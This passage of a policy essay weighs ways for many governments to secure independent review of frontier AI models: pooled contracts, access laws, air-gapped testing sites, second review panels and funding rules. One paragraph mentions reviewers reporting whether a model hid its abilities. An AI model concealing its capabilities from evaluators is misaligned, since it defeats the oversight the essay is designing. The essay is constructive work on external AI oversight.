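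The collaborative does best on refusal because, as a bulk buyer, it can take its money to another developer. But it would be a poor judge of its own purchases. Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and an organisation that exists to spread AI would face a similar conflict. A better arrangement would have the collaborative negotiate the contract and a separate body, answerable to the buyers, do the review.

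The Paris Call is the only one of these proposals that developers of frontier models have signed. Anthropic and OpenAI could keep their promises and still have to turn reviewers away, because the American government has made no promises. In June it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in a single day.

### Remedies and what they would cost

#### Buying together

Forty governments could sign one contract that gave their review body access to the model, kept tested versions available and required notice of changes. Each government would be less tempted to leave a boycott to the others, since they would all negotiate and pay through the same office. But each ministry would have less freedom, and agreeing on terms would probably cause months of delay.

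The states could also pay for access. In the earlier invented example, access cost the developer 30 million dollars and each state's business was worth 2 million dollars. Split among forty states, the cost would be 750,000 dollars each. That is a lot to add to a 2-million-dollar contract, but the reviewers would owe the developer nothing because they would be paying it.

Mottley wants the right to switch a model off to be a condition of purchase. The clause would be easy to write, but a hospital cannot exercise that right if its staff have forgotten how to work without the model. Hospitals would need to keep their old procedures and practise them, which takes staff time every year.

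#### A legal duty to give access

A law can compel a developer to accept review, at least in a market the developer does not want to lose. The EU already has such powers. If a small state passed the same law, developers might stop selling there. The state could instead admit only models the EU had examined, and ask the EU to share its reports. Developers would want protection for their secrets, and the EU would have to spend time helping countries that do not pay for its staff. The small state would also depend heavily on one reviewer.

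A law in the host state would be stronger, because the developer could not avoid it by leaving a foreign market. The law would have to name foreign reviewers and limit the government's power to suspend their access on security grounds. The United States has little reason to pass such a law now, but it might if it wanted other countries to trust American models more than Chinese ones.

#### Secure testing sites

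Developers worry that reviewers could leak a model's weights. Reviewers could therefore travel to a guarded site in the host state and work on computers with no outside connection. WHO's inspectors similarly visit the smallpox vault in Atlanta without removing the virus.

Travel and security checks would make each review slower and more expensive. The host state could refuse visas or censor the results. Before testing began, the parties should agree which findings reviewers could share outside the site. For example, reviewers might be allowed to report whether the model hid its abilities, but not how the model worked.

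A review site in the United States could not have kept operating under the June order, which also barred foreign nationals inside the country. A treaty could protect reviewers from such orders for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, so that they could finish their work. If the host state refused, it might still agree to tell the review body whether it had restricted a model for safety reasons and what had changed when it lifted the restriction, neither of which outsiders could tell in June.

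#### A second panel

Two review panels are worth paying for only if they have different evidence. Suppose a review body can spend its budget on one strong panel that misses a dangerous flaw 12 per cent of the time, or on two weaker panels that each miss it 20 per cent of the time. If the two panels have separate evidence, both miss the flaw only 4 per cent of the time. If they read the same file from the developer, and the flaw can't be detected from one such file in ten, both miss it about 11 per cent of the time, barely better than the strong panel.

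The buyers should appoint the second panel and make sure it can run its own tests. The Pacific Islands Forum chose good scientists to examine the Fukushima release, but they could not take any samples. Two panels can also disagree, and a ministry without experts may not know which to believe. Each panel should therefore have to write down what evidence would change its mind.

#### Money and staff

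An average AI institute costs about 10 million dollars a year, or 250,000 dollars per state if forty states share the cost. Most governments could afford that, but the payments need to be compulsory for members. The biosafety roster relied on donations, and its fund was empty when countries might have used it.

The body should also pay for its own computing power instead of accepting credits from developers. It could require staff to declare their interests, sell any shares in AI companies and wait a year or two before joining a developer they had reviewed. These rules would put off some good candidates, since developers pay far more. Excluding everyone who had worked for a developer would be worse, and would repeat the mistake of the biosafety guidance group, which shut out most of the experienced regulators along with the companies. Former employees of developers could instead help design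 the tests and leave others to judge their old employer's model.
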